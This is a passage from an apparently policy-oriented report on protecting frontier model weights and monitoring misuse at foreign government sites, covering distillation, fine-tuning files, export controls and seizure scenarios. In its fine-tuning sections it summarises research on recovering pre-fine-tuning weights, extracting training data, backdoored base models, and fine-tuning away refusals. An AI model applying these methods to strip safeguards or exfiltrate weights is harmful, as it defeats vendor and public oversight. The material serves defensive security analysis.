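A connected server gives Google some warning of distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to look for unusually heavy use, and a server running at full speed all night would stand out in the exported token counts. But a ministry that had paid for the whole server and was using it to translate its archives would look much the same. To identify the companies behind the February campaigns, Anthropic looked beyond volume and compared internet addresses, request metadata and the timing of traffic across thousands of accounts. It caught the Chinese developer MiniMax before the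 company had released the model it was training. The vendor would get none of this information from an air-gapped site.

The vendor also can't ban individual users if the customer manages the accounts. Bans are an imperfect defence even in the cloud, where Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved to another. On site, the vendor would have to cut off the whole ministry instead. Google can do that to a connected server by ending the heartbeat, but DataCentreNews UK reports that Google says it can't remotely shut down the air-gapped version.

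Other kinds of misuse would also be harder to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of its September report, describes operations by suspected state-sponsored hackers and systems for monitoring dissidents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Chinese influence campaign that OpenAI disclosed in February. OpenAI had learned of the campaign because someone associated with law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. ChatGPT refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. An air-gapped model might also refuse such a request, but the vendor wouldn't know that anyone had made it.

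Investigating a theft would also depend on the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every time the key manager is used to decrypt the weights, so that the owner can trace illicit uses. If a copy of Gemini turned up in another country, Google would want that log from every site with the same model. At an air-gapped site, the log would be in the host's building, and the host would be a suspect.

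### The customer's case for silence

A government can reasonably answer that monitoring that catches criminals also collects state secrets. Anthropic says it published its cases partly to help other developers and governments recognise similar threats. An official in a friendly country could conclude from the same cases that American companies examine what foreign governments type and share some of it with the authorities, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate. The official could object to that without planning anything improper, because a defence ministry's ordinary questions might reveal which weapons it is short of.

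SiliconANGLE reports that on-site Gemini gives customers audit logging and detailed access controls. A ministry can use these to investigate its own staff, which works well against a rogue employee but not when the ministry itself is misusing the model.

A vendor that hides its model's reasoning can also make the customer less safe. O'Shei objects to the practice because the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. A ministry that lets a model act on its systems therefore has a strong reason to want the full text, but the vendor has a strong reason to refuse because that text is also the best material for distillation.

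### Partial remedies

A vendor can put its misuse filters inside the TEE, where attestation would reveal any change to them. The filters would block some requests without sending anything to the vendor, but would go out of date between updates. They also have to allow for a customer's legitimate work, since a police force may need to discuss crimes that a public chatbot would refuse to discuss. Google's terms for air-gapped sites make customers responsible for the results if they change or disable safety filters, where the service permits it.

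Limits on use can slow distillation. If the vendor capped the server at a tenth of the assumed rate, the server would still produce about 2.6 billion tokens a month, and a much lower cap would probably be too low for a large ministry. Limits aimed at suspicious patterns might work better, such as slowing an account that sends thousands of near-identical prompts, but a host could spread those prompts across accounts for many invented employees. The American agencies also suggest subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but it is hard to imagine a vendor doing this to a ministry that might act on the altered answers.

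Records the customer keeps are useful if it later agrees to show them. Google's terms for air-gapped sites require security measures such as access logs and prompt notice of a breach. A hardware security module could sign each log entry so that any later change would be detectable, but it couldn't sign an event that the host's software never recorded. Records from inside the TEE would be more promising, because the vendor's software there could count blocked requests by category without keeping any text. The ministry could inspect those totals before a technician took them off site, and the vendor could withhold the next model until it received them.

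## What fine-tuning leaves behind at the site

A general model may not know a country's benefit rules or write its smaller languages well, so a government that hosts one will often want to adapt it. The method it chooses determines which new files are left on the site. Some methods only add text to the prompt, while others create a second copy of the vendor's weights that also contains the customer's information.

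### Four ways to adapt a model

The simplest way to adapt a model is to write instructions that the application places before every user's question. An education ministry might tell the model to give pupils hints before solutions. This adds a short text file at the site without changing the weights.

In document retrieval, software searches the customer's files for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. To search by meaning, it converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. The site holds both the documents and an index of embeddings. If the ministry withdraws a document, it can delete that document from the index, and later answers will no longer draw on it.

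The other two ways are kinds of fine-tuning, and both need a set of training examples, usually questions paired with good answers. Training an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, while full fine-tuning alters them and produces a new checkpoint as large as the original.

| Method | New files on the site | Can they run without the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A text file | No |
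| Document retrieval | The documents and a search index | No |
| Adapter, kept separate | The training examples and a small file of weight changes | No |
| Adapter, merged into the model | The training examples and a full checkpoint | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | The training examples and a full checkpoint, sometimes with the saved state of the training run | Yes |

### What OpenAI and Google allow

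OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot in Estonia, where students use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI doesn't name the technique, and instructions plus retrieval might be enough without fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's rules, localisation can affect language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If local law requires the model to leave something out, the answer has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

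A version for the United Arab Emirates seems to go further. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 to adapt an existing model to the local dialect, culture and law through post-training (further training after the main run). Post-training produces an adapter or a new checkpoint, but OpenAI could do it in the United States and send only the result. The site would then have no training files, but any Emirati data in the training set would have to leave the country. When OpenAI launched its programme for governments, it promised that local data centres would make it easier for countries to customise AI privately with their own data, which suggests that some of this training could eventually happen on site.

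Google Cloud lists two interfaces for its connected Gemini server, one for chatting with the model and one for listing the available models. Neither can train the model, so customers have to adapt it with instructions and retrieval.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists the services that the US Defense Department has provisionally authorised at Impact Level 6, the level for secret information. The list includes Gemini, a document search service and text embeddings, which is most of what retrieval needs, but no service for tuning Gemini. Google may offer services that are not on the list, and its contract terms for air-gapped sites define a "Fine-Tuned Google Model", so it has at least prepared for the possibility of tuning there. Customers can fine-tune Gemini today by following Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, but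 those instructions are for Google's own cloud, so the training examples have to go there.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. The most common kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, assumes that fine-tuning changes each matrix in a fairly simple way. If W is the original matrix and W' the adapted one, then:

W' = W + BA

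If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only B and A.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix W contains about 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, B and A each contain 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, so the adapter adds 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the original. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for W.

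An adapter can't run by itself because, in the same formula, it only supplies a small correction to W's output. This part of the model receives 8,192 numbers at a time. A reduces them to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192 to produce the correction. A thief who stole an adapter for Gemini would still need Gemini's own weights to use it. But if the customer adapted an open-weight model, the thief can download the original and reproduce the customer's version exactly.

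Software can also add BA to W and save the result, so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The saved matrix again has 67.1 million numbers. A merged checkpoint, like one from full fine-tuning, contains the vendor's whole model in slightly altered form, and a thief could run either one immediately. If a vendor protects the original with attestation but leaves one of these checkpoints unencrypted on a backup drive, the host can still take essentially the same model.

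### Recovering the original from adapted copies

Someone who has several versions of a model, each with a different LoRA adapter merged in, can recover the original weights. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) assumed an attacker who has the full weights of these merged versions but neither the original model nor the separate adapters.

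For each matrix, the method averages the adapted versions for a rough guess at W. It subtracts this guess from each version and keeps the strongest r components of the difference as an estimate of that version's adapter. It then subtracts each estimated adapter from its version, averages the results for a better guess at W, and repeats. This works because the versions share W but have different adapters.

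Five versions were enough for an image classifier and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The language model Mistral 7B required eight versions after one kind of fine-tuning and twelve after another. The attack requires no training data and doesn't involve running the models. On a cluster of desktop GPUs, it takes less than five minutes for Mistral.

A host with a single merged checkpoint already has a working frontier model, so recovering the original adds less than the result might suggest. Recovery matters most if the fine-tuning was what made the model safe. Horwitz and colleagues reversed Mistral's alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to follow human preferences. A vendor that did its safety training separately for each country, using LoRA, could expose the model as it was before that training, while one that completed safety training before adding national adapters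 would expose only the safe version.

The original paper reported no known defence. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that moves the strongest components of each weight matrix out of the model and into the adapter. The model left on the device is useless without an authorised adapter. Without the missing components, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced incoherent images, and Llama 3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 8,793. The recovery attack no longer produced weights close to the originals.

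Retraining worked somewhat better for the attacker. Ahn and colleagues scored how well the images matched their prompts. After training on 100,000 examples, the stripped model's score rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original. The researchers exclude physical attacks and assume that a TEE protects the keys that restore the model. Their method might hinder someone who copies a disk, but a host that can defeat the TEE would get the keys too.

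### Learning what the customer trained on

Fine-tuning files can also reveal the customer's data. A ministry that trains on its own records and is the model's only user learns nothing new by attacking the files. The risk is greater if a hospital or company supplied the training examples, if staff from other agencies can query the model, or if a file leaves the site.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) needed only the original and fine-tuned weights to search a large public collection for texts that would push the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones. The search finds substitutes for the private examples rather than the examples themselves, but they can be good substitutes. A news classifier trained on them reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and a benchmark of 88%.

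*LoRA-Leak* (2025) studies the narrower question of whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker again has both the original and the adapted model but knows nothing about the dataset. With a police adapter, the attack could confirm that the police had a file on a particular person. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) investigates whether an attacker can identify the subject of the training data from the adapter alone, even for datasets the attacker has never seen.

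On a Gemini server, the original weights are kept inside the TEE, so a host would have to break into it before attacks that compare two sets of weights could work. Adapters for open-weight models lack this protection, and customers should guard them as carefully as the data used to train them.

#### Extraction by asking questions

Ordinary users may be able to extract training examples without access to any files. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) describes a method that relies on a fine-tuned model being more confident when it repeats text from its training set. Where an answer could continue in several ways, the method compares the fine-tuned model's behaviour with a base model's and keeps the version that looks most like memorised text. On average, it reconstructed examples 9.96% better than asking for them directly.

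The attacker needs to know part of a training example, such as a patient's symptoms but not the doctor's diagnosis, and the model's probabilities for the words it produces. A vendor that hides those probabilities to hinder distillation also protects its customers' data. Li and Wang tested only full fine-tuning, so their figures don't apply to adapters.

A contributor to the training set can make extraction easier by planting examples in it. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 50 planted examples raised nearly word-for-word extraction to 3.71 times its normal rate for Qwen2.5-14B and, on a different dataset, to 3.08 times for Llama-3.1-8B. If a government built a national model from many agencies' records, any of those agencies could plant such examples.

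#### A vendor that wants the data

The customer also has to trust whoever supplied the original model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from their training. After a customer fine-tuned such a model on private data, the same instruction made it repeat the customer's questions. In one test with 5,000 examples, the researchers recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly, and up to 94.9% if they already knew the opening words.

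The models were open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but a vendor could train a model with secret weights in the same way, and the customer would have less chance of noticing. Zhang and colleagues found no defence that worked without making the model much less useful. They trace the problem to training that scores the model on reproducing the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools, so customers could start by training on the answers alone.

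The vendor also has to be able to query the fine-tuned model, which it can't do remotely at an air-gapped site. The air gap therefore makes the customer's data safer from Google, though it also makes it harder for Google to supervise its weights.

Other attacks tamper with the training process. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that hides instructions in the code that comes with a model. These make the model memorise passwords and access keys during fine-tuning, and the attacker later retrieves them by querying the model. *MineGrad* (2026) describes altering the base model and the adapter's structure so that the gradients, the corrections calculated during training, reveal the training data. A ministry that can inspect the vendor's source code and build the program itself has some protection against malicious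 code, but inspecting the code won't reveal a backdoor in secret weights.

### Fine-tuning away the refusals

If the vendor lets a host fine-tune a model, the host can remove the model's safeguards without stealing it. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues, which found that as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. The attacker only needs to be able to submit training examples. A tuning service inside a perfect TEE could therefore keep the weights secret and still produce a model that helps the host do what the vendor forbids. For example, OpenAI prohibits using its models for persecution or mass surveillance in any country, but a host that controlled the training data could train the model to ignore that rule.

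In its own cloud, a vendor can screen the examples before training and test the model afterwards. On an air-gapped site, it would have to automate those checks. Inspecting the adapter file would be convenient because a program could do it without reading the ministry's training data. *Spectral Geometry* reports that the pattern of changes in an adapter reflects the purpose of the training, and *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in the same kind of changes.

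*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) gives reasons not to rely on this. It tests a repair that deletes an adapter's two strongest components, which is meant to restore the model's refusals. An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it by spreading the harmful change over more components. The repair also failed on some ordinary adapters, so the researchers built a detector to warn of failures. They calibrated it on 75 harmless adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught only 3 of 14 failures.

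Deleting four components restored refusals to between 98% and 100% in all nine tests on mixed adapters. But the detector's statistics could not indicate how many components to delete from a given adapter, and deleting too many risks removing what the customer legitimately taught the model. A vendor would probably do better to have the software inside the TEE test the fine-tuned model on a secret set of dangerous questions and block deployment if the model answers them.

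### Who owns the files

Google Cloud's terms for air-gapped sites, last changed in April 2026, treat an adapter differently from a retrained Google model. The table shows how they apply to each kind of file, including kinds that Google may not yet let customers create with Gemini.

| File | Who owns it | When the contract ends | Google's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The customer | The customer keeps them | No training on them without the customer's permission |
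| Adapter made from the customer's data | Google claims nothing except its own existing intellectual property | No specific duty to delete, and no promise of export | No specific rule |
| Fine-tuned Google model | Google owns the intellectual property, and the customer has sole use | The customer must delete it | None |
| Customer's own model, or one it obtained elsewhere, tuned on site | Google claims nothing except its own existing intellectual property | The customer keeps it, subject to any other licence | No specific rule |

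When the contract ends, the customer must delete any fine-tuned Google model, and Google promises not to use it afterwards. Some Google services let customers export fine-tuned models during the contract. But customers may access Gemini only through Google's interfaces, and they may not download any part of it or of its fine-tuned versions.

Even if Google let a departing customer take its adapter, the adapter would be of little use. B and A correct one W, and the next version of Gemini will have different weights. The customer would have to train a new adapter for each upgrade, and another for a rival's model. The training examples would remain useful, but the terms forbid using Gemini's output to create or improve similar models. If a ministry had Gemini draft the answers in its examples, it might not be allowed to fine-tune a competing model on them.

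The sole-use rule protects the customer's secrets but also prevents Google from checking what the customer has done to the model. The terms bar Google from accessing a fine-tuned Gemini, even though its own staff may run the server that holds it. Google can suspend a customer it suspects of certain violations, but its suspicion would have to come from something other than inspecting the model. An automatic test of refusals that reported only a pass or a fail would reveal much less than an inspection, but a customer could argue that it counts as access, so a vendor would be wise to write the test into the contract.

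Google has not said publicly who would hold the key to a fine-tuned Gemini on an air-gapped site. A full checkpoint combines the vendor's secret weights with traces of the customer's data, so each side has a reason not to let the other hold the only key. If the fine-tuning is kept in a separate adapter, the vendor could encrypt the original weights with its key and the customer could encrypt the adapter with its own. Only the trusted execution environment (TEE) would combine them. Either side could then withdraw its key, which would take effect at the next restart, without having to trust the other to delete anything.

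### Protecting the training itself

Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude fine-tuning from the scope of their design, though they consider confidential computing relevant to it. They also note that an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data may count as the model owner. If a ministry did this, there could be two model owners, each with information to protect from the other.

Training inside a TEE also conflicts with RAND's rule that only the model's answers may leave the TEE, because a fine-tuning job has to save a file. The software would need to encrypt any full checkpoint before writing it to disk. It could let adapters out more freely, because a limit on file size would stop someone from passing off the whole model as an adapter. It would also have to limit the number of adapters, because a host could request thousands, and each may carry a little information about the secret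 weights used to compute it.

Cryptographers have designed protocols that let a model owner and a data owner fine-tune a model together without revealing their secrets to each other. *VeilTune* (2026) found that three of them, SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, leak the adapter they are meant to protect. During training, the data owner sees some intermediate results, such as the model's scores for possible answers, and can distill the adapter by training its own to reproduce them.

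*VeilTune* aims to protect private adapters for models whose original weights are public. Google and OpenAI would need to protect the original weights, which are their main secret. Fine-tuning at a foreign site still means decrypting those weights inside a TEE, where the host could use an interposer to monitor the memory during training, as it could during inference.

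## What law and contracts require of sites abroad, and what remains if they fail

The United States has no export rule that specifically lists AI model weights. It had one from January 2025 to November 2026 but never enforced it. American export law applies to foreign sites mainly through controls on chips, and leaves protection of the model to the vendor's security policy and its contract with the customer.

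### The rule that would have covered weights

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days in office. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a company would have needed a licence to send model weights anywhere in the world if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Officials would have refused applications by default.

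A fixed threshold of this kind covers less over time. One estimate is that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using an eighth as many, and would not need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* could apply even to weights produced outside the United States, so a developer couldn't always escape it by training abroad. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes an exception for recipients if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in one of the listed allied and partner countries.

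In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when an interim rule removed most of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the entry for model weights among the deletions.

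Frontier model weights are no longer on the US export control list, so an American company can send them to a friendly foreign ministry. It still has to check the rules on particular users, such as military intelligence services in China and Russia. China, by contrast, proposed draft controls in October 2026 that would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas. A Chinese developer might then need permission to install one in a foreign government's building.

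### Control by letter

The Commerce Department can also restrict a model without publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered exports and re-exports of the two models, and transfers of them within a foreign country. It also treated remote use by a foreigner as an export and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted those employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

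The department relied on its powers to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to require a licence where an item might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner in the world. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

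The doubt about remote access matters less for a site abroad, because sending the weights file there is much closer to an ordinary export. The ban on foreign staff would matter more, because if the department issued a similar order for a model in a cloud with local operators, it would bar the people who maintain the servers. The order would also come too late to stop the export of any copy already at the site.

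### Chips as the point of control

In November 2025 the department approved the export of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to the Emirati company G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) gives the number as 35,000, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total. It was very probably 35,000 each, because the article adds that this was enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. An earlier Just Security article, *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, estimated that a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could hold up to 2.5 million Blackwell chips, or one for every 2 kilowatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, which is much closer to 100 than the 35 megawatts that half as many would need.

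The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to these sales, which could cover anything from site guards to monthly reports on who rents the chips. By July 2026, only a first batch of chips had reached G42.

The department then removed the licence requirement for selected recipients in the UAE. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the country into the export category that includes long-standing NATO allies, but keeps a special restriction on AI chips. They can enter the UAE without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list, which includes:

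- UAE government agencies, among them the defence ministry, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and the related company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

Anthropic isn't on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary has to decide within 30 days.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the department announces otherwise. The law firm Covington's note *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the two companies can avoid this by becoming American companies before then. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will do so, with mostly American investors. This would give Washington more oversight of the company, but its data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi. The approvals for the UAE's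 government agencies, which are part of the host state, have no expiry date.

Just Security notes that the security conditions on the earlier shipments came from the export licences, so they don't apply to shipments that need no licence. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE and can still restrict particular uses and users. But a vendor that installs a model on newly imported chips can no longer assume that the US government has set security requirements for the building.

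The interim rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), tightened the controls elsewhere. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction. A seller would now need a licence to supply a Singaporean agency with a server for connected Gemini, but might not need one if Google bought and used the server itself. Although the rule is meant to stop chip smuggling, it could therefore encourage AI vendors to own the hardware, which would also make their weights more secure.

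The same rule restricts chips for data centres, wherever they are, that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The eight H200s in a connected Gemini server add up to about 1% of the threshold.

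### What OpenAI promises

With no export rule on weights in force, a vendor's own commitments matter more. In May 2025 OpenAI published three for its partnerships with governments. It promised layers of protection that would grow with its models' abilities, including hardware-backed security and defences against physical attack, insiders and supply-chain tampering. It also promised that nobody would gain access to its models or systems "without our direct approval". Finally, it promised to assess the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models might be "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

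The promise about access is the hardest to keep abroad. OpenAI can refuse to give a G42 engineer a password, but it can't keep out police who have a warrant or soldiers who enter without one. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "access" includes physical access to a server, which matters because an electrician with no password could still attach an interposer to the memory.

The risk assessment takes place before deployment, and OpenAI doesn't commit to repeating it if conditions in the country change. A model that was safe to install under one government could therefore remain on site under the next, with no new assessment until OpenAI wanted to install another model.

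OpenAI also doesn't name a level on RAND's security scale, an outside auditor, or the party that will hold the keys to the weights. It doesn't list any environments it considers incompatible or say what it would do if it lost a site. Some of this may be in private agreements, since OpenAI says it works closely with the US government, including the officials responsible for export controls. A government choosing between vendors can't tell from the public commitments what would happen to its site in an emergency.

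### Whether the owner of the data centre counts as an attacker

Anthropic made more specific promises, which led to a dispute about what they covered. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety commitments, required some of its models to meet a security standard called ASL-3. Under that standard, Anthropic would be highly protected against most attackers trying to steal model weights, including corporate espionage teams. The policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders from this commitment, defining them as those who had persistent access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access.

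Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in many ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at one of them wanted the weights, the company's espionage team could get physical access to a server, alter the access logs and extract the model. Anthropic would therefore be unprotected against a kind of attacker listed in its own policy. Habryka thought such a theft unlikely but not absurd. The post estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about 6% that one of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within a year.

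Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including its partners' clouds. He later said that a 14 May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was outside the policy's scope, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve such a theft.

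Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own employees, perhaps with some contractors, and estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky took it to mean anyone with authorised access, as is common in security, and didn't believe that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. Habryka's reading fits the policy better, because the policy's list of covered attackers includes "internal employees" and its definitions of insider risk appear to divide up that group. Karnofsky accepted that the next version should be clearer.

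The ASL-3 standard would not have covered a foreign ministry's attempt to extract Claude from a server in its own building, whatever "insider" meant, because the policy also excluded insiders acting for a state and state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so Anthropic would fall behind if it alone slowed down to add protections. The old dispute is therefore a poor guide to Anthropic's present commitments, but it shows why a contract for a site abroad should name the operator, the landlord and the host state, and specify which of them the security is supposed to withstand.

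### When the host takes the site

A government that breaks its contract can lose the lawsuit and still keep the server. The vendor must then rely on technical measures it set up beforehand. The table shows what protection would remain in four situations.

| Event | What stays on the hardware | What can still protect the weights at a connected site | What can still protect them at an air-gapped site |
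|---|---|---|---|
| The host seizes the site | Encrypted weights, logs and fine-tuning files, plus readable weights while the server runs | Ending the heartbeat and refusing to release the key again | Tamper sensors, and an expiry date if the vendor built one in |
| A new government takes over | Everything, with the service running as before | The same controls, if the vendor decides to use them | An expiry date, or withholding the next key if the vendor brings it in person |
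| The vendor has to leave | Whatever its staff didn't erase | The same controls, which the vendor can use from home | Erasing the keys and weights before departure |
| A missile hits the site | Any disks that survive, with encrypted weights | Loss of power, and a key kept in another country | Loss of power, and a key module that erases itself if damaged |

When Washington announced the Gulf deals in 2025, Just Security raised the possibility that a Gulf state might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough, or if the state concluded that the United States wasn't honouring a deal. If it succeeded, it would also control any models running on them.

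A sudden raid is a bad way to steal a model, because if soldiers cut the power, they get only the encrypted file. A host that wanted a copy would do better to leave the vendor's contract in force, keep the server running and have engineers quietly try to extract the key or the weights. It might already have one or the other by the time it announced the seizure.

A host might also seize a site just to keep using the model. It would lose access to the model at a connected site within about half an hour of Google ending the heartbeat, but at an air-gapped site with its own key manager, it could keep using the model for as long as the hardware lasted or the licence allowed. Tamper sensors wouldn't prevent this, because the host can use the model without opening the case. The United States could refuse to export more chips to that country, but this would only punish the seizure and make the site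 harder to expand.

Some commentators have proposed "data embassies", in which American law would govern data stored in a foreign data centre. This would strengthen the vendor's claim in court and might make a seizure more damaging to the host's diplomatic relations. But like an ordinary embassy, a data embassy would be protected only as long as the host's police stayed outside.

### A new government, or an order to leave

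A change of government may give the vendor no clear moment to act. The new ministers inherit the building, the operators' accounts, and any encrypted files their predecessors copied. The service keeps running, and the new government may promise to honour the contract. Shutting the model down immediately might turn a friendly government hostile, but waiting gives the new government time to examine the hardware.

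A short renewal period makes this decision easier, because the vendor can let permission lapse instead of sending a shutdown command during a crisis. The contract could also list events, such as a coup or the replacement of the approved operators, that suspend renewal until both sides agree on new terms.

The US government can change too. Just Security questioned in 2025 whether the Gulf deals would survive a change in party control of Congress and the White House. A later administration could restore the licence requirement for new chips going to the UAE, or order American vendors to withdraw from particular sites.

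A vendor that expects such an order may still have staff inside the site, unlike one whose site the host has just seized. Those staff can destroy the keys, erase the encrypted weights and shut down the servers before they leave. The host might object that this violates its contract, and could lock the doors if it learned of the plan. Staff who are citizens of the host country could face prosecution for following the vendor's instructions.

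If the vendor leaves an air-gapped installation running, its security updates will stop. American export rules could make them hard to resume, since a patch or replacement part might need a licence. An order designed to keep a model away from foreigners could therefore leave an existing foreign copy with known flaws that the vendor isn't allowed to fix. Any such order should include an exception for security updates and for staff whose job is to erase the model.

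### What happened in Bahrain and the UAE

Just Security reports that data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles during the 2026 war with Iran. Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain data centres again in July after a ceasefire collapsed. In a video, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the Stargate UAE campus, where OpenAI is a partner.

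If a missile destroys the site, the vendor still has other copies of its model. The customer may lose more, because if local law requires it to keep records inside the country, its logs, fine-tuning files and search indexes may have no backup outside missile range.

A strike that cuts the power leaves no readable copy of the weights. Disks can survive in the rubble, though, and the guards and cameras that protected them may be gone. Anyone who collects the disks gets only encrypted files, unless the device that holds the key was in the same building and also survived. This is a reason to keep the key outside the host country.

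A defence ministry is likely to need its model most when the network fails. A connected Gemini server would shut down soon after losing contact with Google, even if it was undamaged. An air-gapped server could keep working, which gives the customer a strong reason to prefer one. The vendor can't fully address that concern without giving up some control over the key, and it wouldn't know whether an air-gapped server was still in service, destroyed or on its way to an enemy laboratory.

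An invading army is a greater danger to the weights than a missile, because it might capture the server intact, with the power on and the operators present. The vendor and the host would both want the server erased, since it holds the vendor's model as well as logs and documents containing the host's secrets. Local staff could do this quickly if the vendor had given them an emergency command that destroys the keys and then cuts the power. They should be able to use it without permission from abroad, since the invader may already have cut the cables. A disgruntled operator could misuse the command, but this would cause an outage that the vendor could repair with a new key.

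### The argument over sites in the Gulf

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the United States gains more by binding its partners to American technology than by keeping the technology at home. A country that depends on American chips, cloud services and models has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. The Gulf states also offer cheap energy and plentiful capital. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the UAE's new status by the two countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to prevent sensitive technology from being diverted. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

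Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, has argued that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Core42 has an interest in this view because the rule lets it receive chips without a licence.

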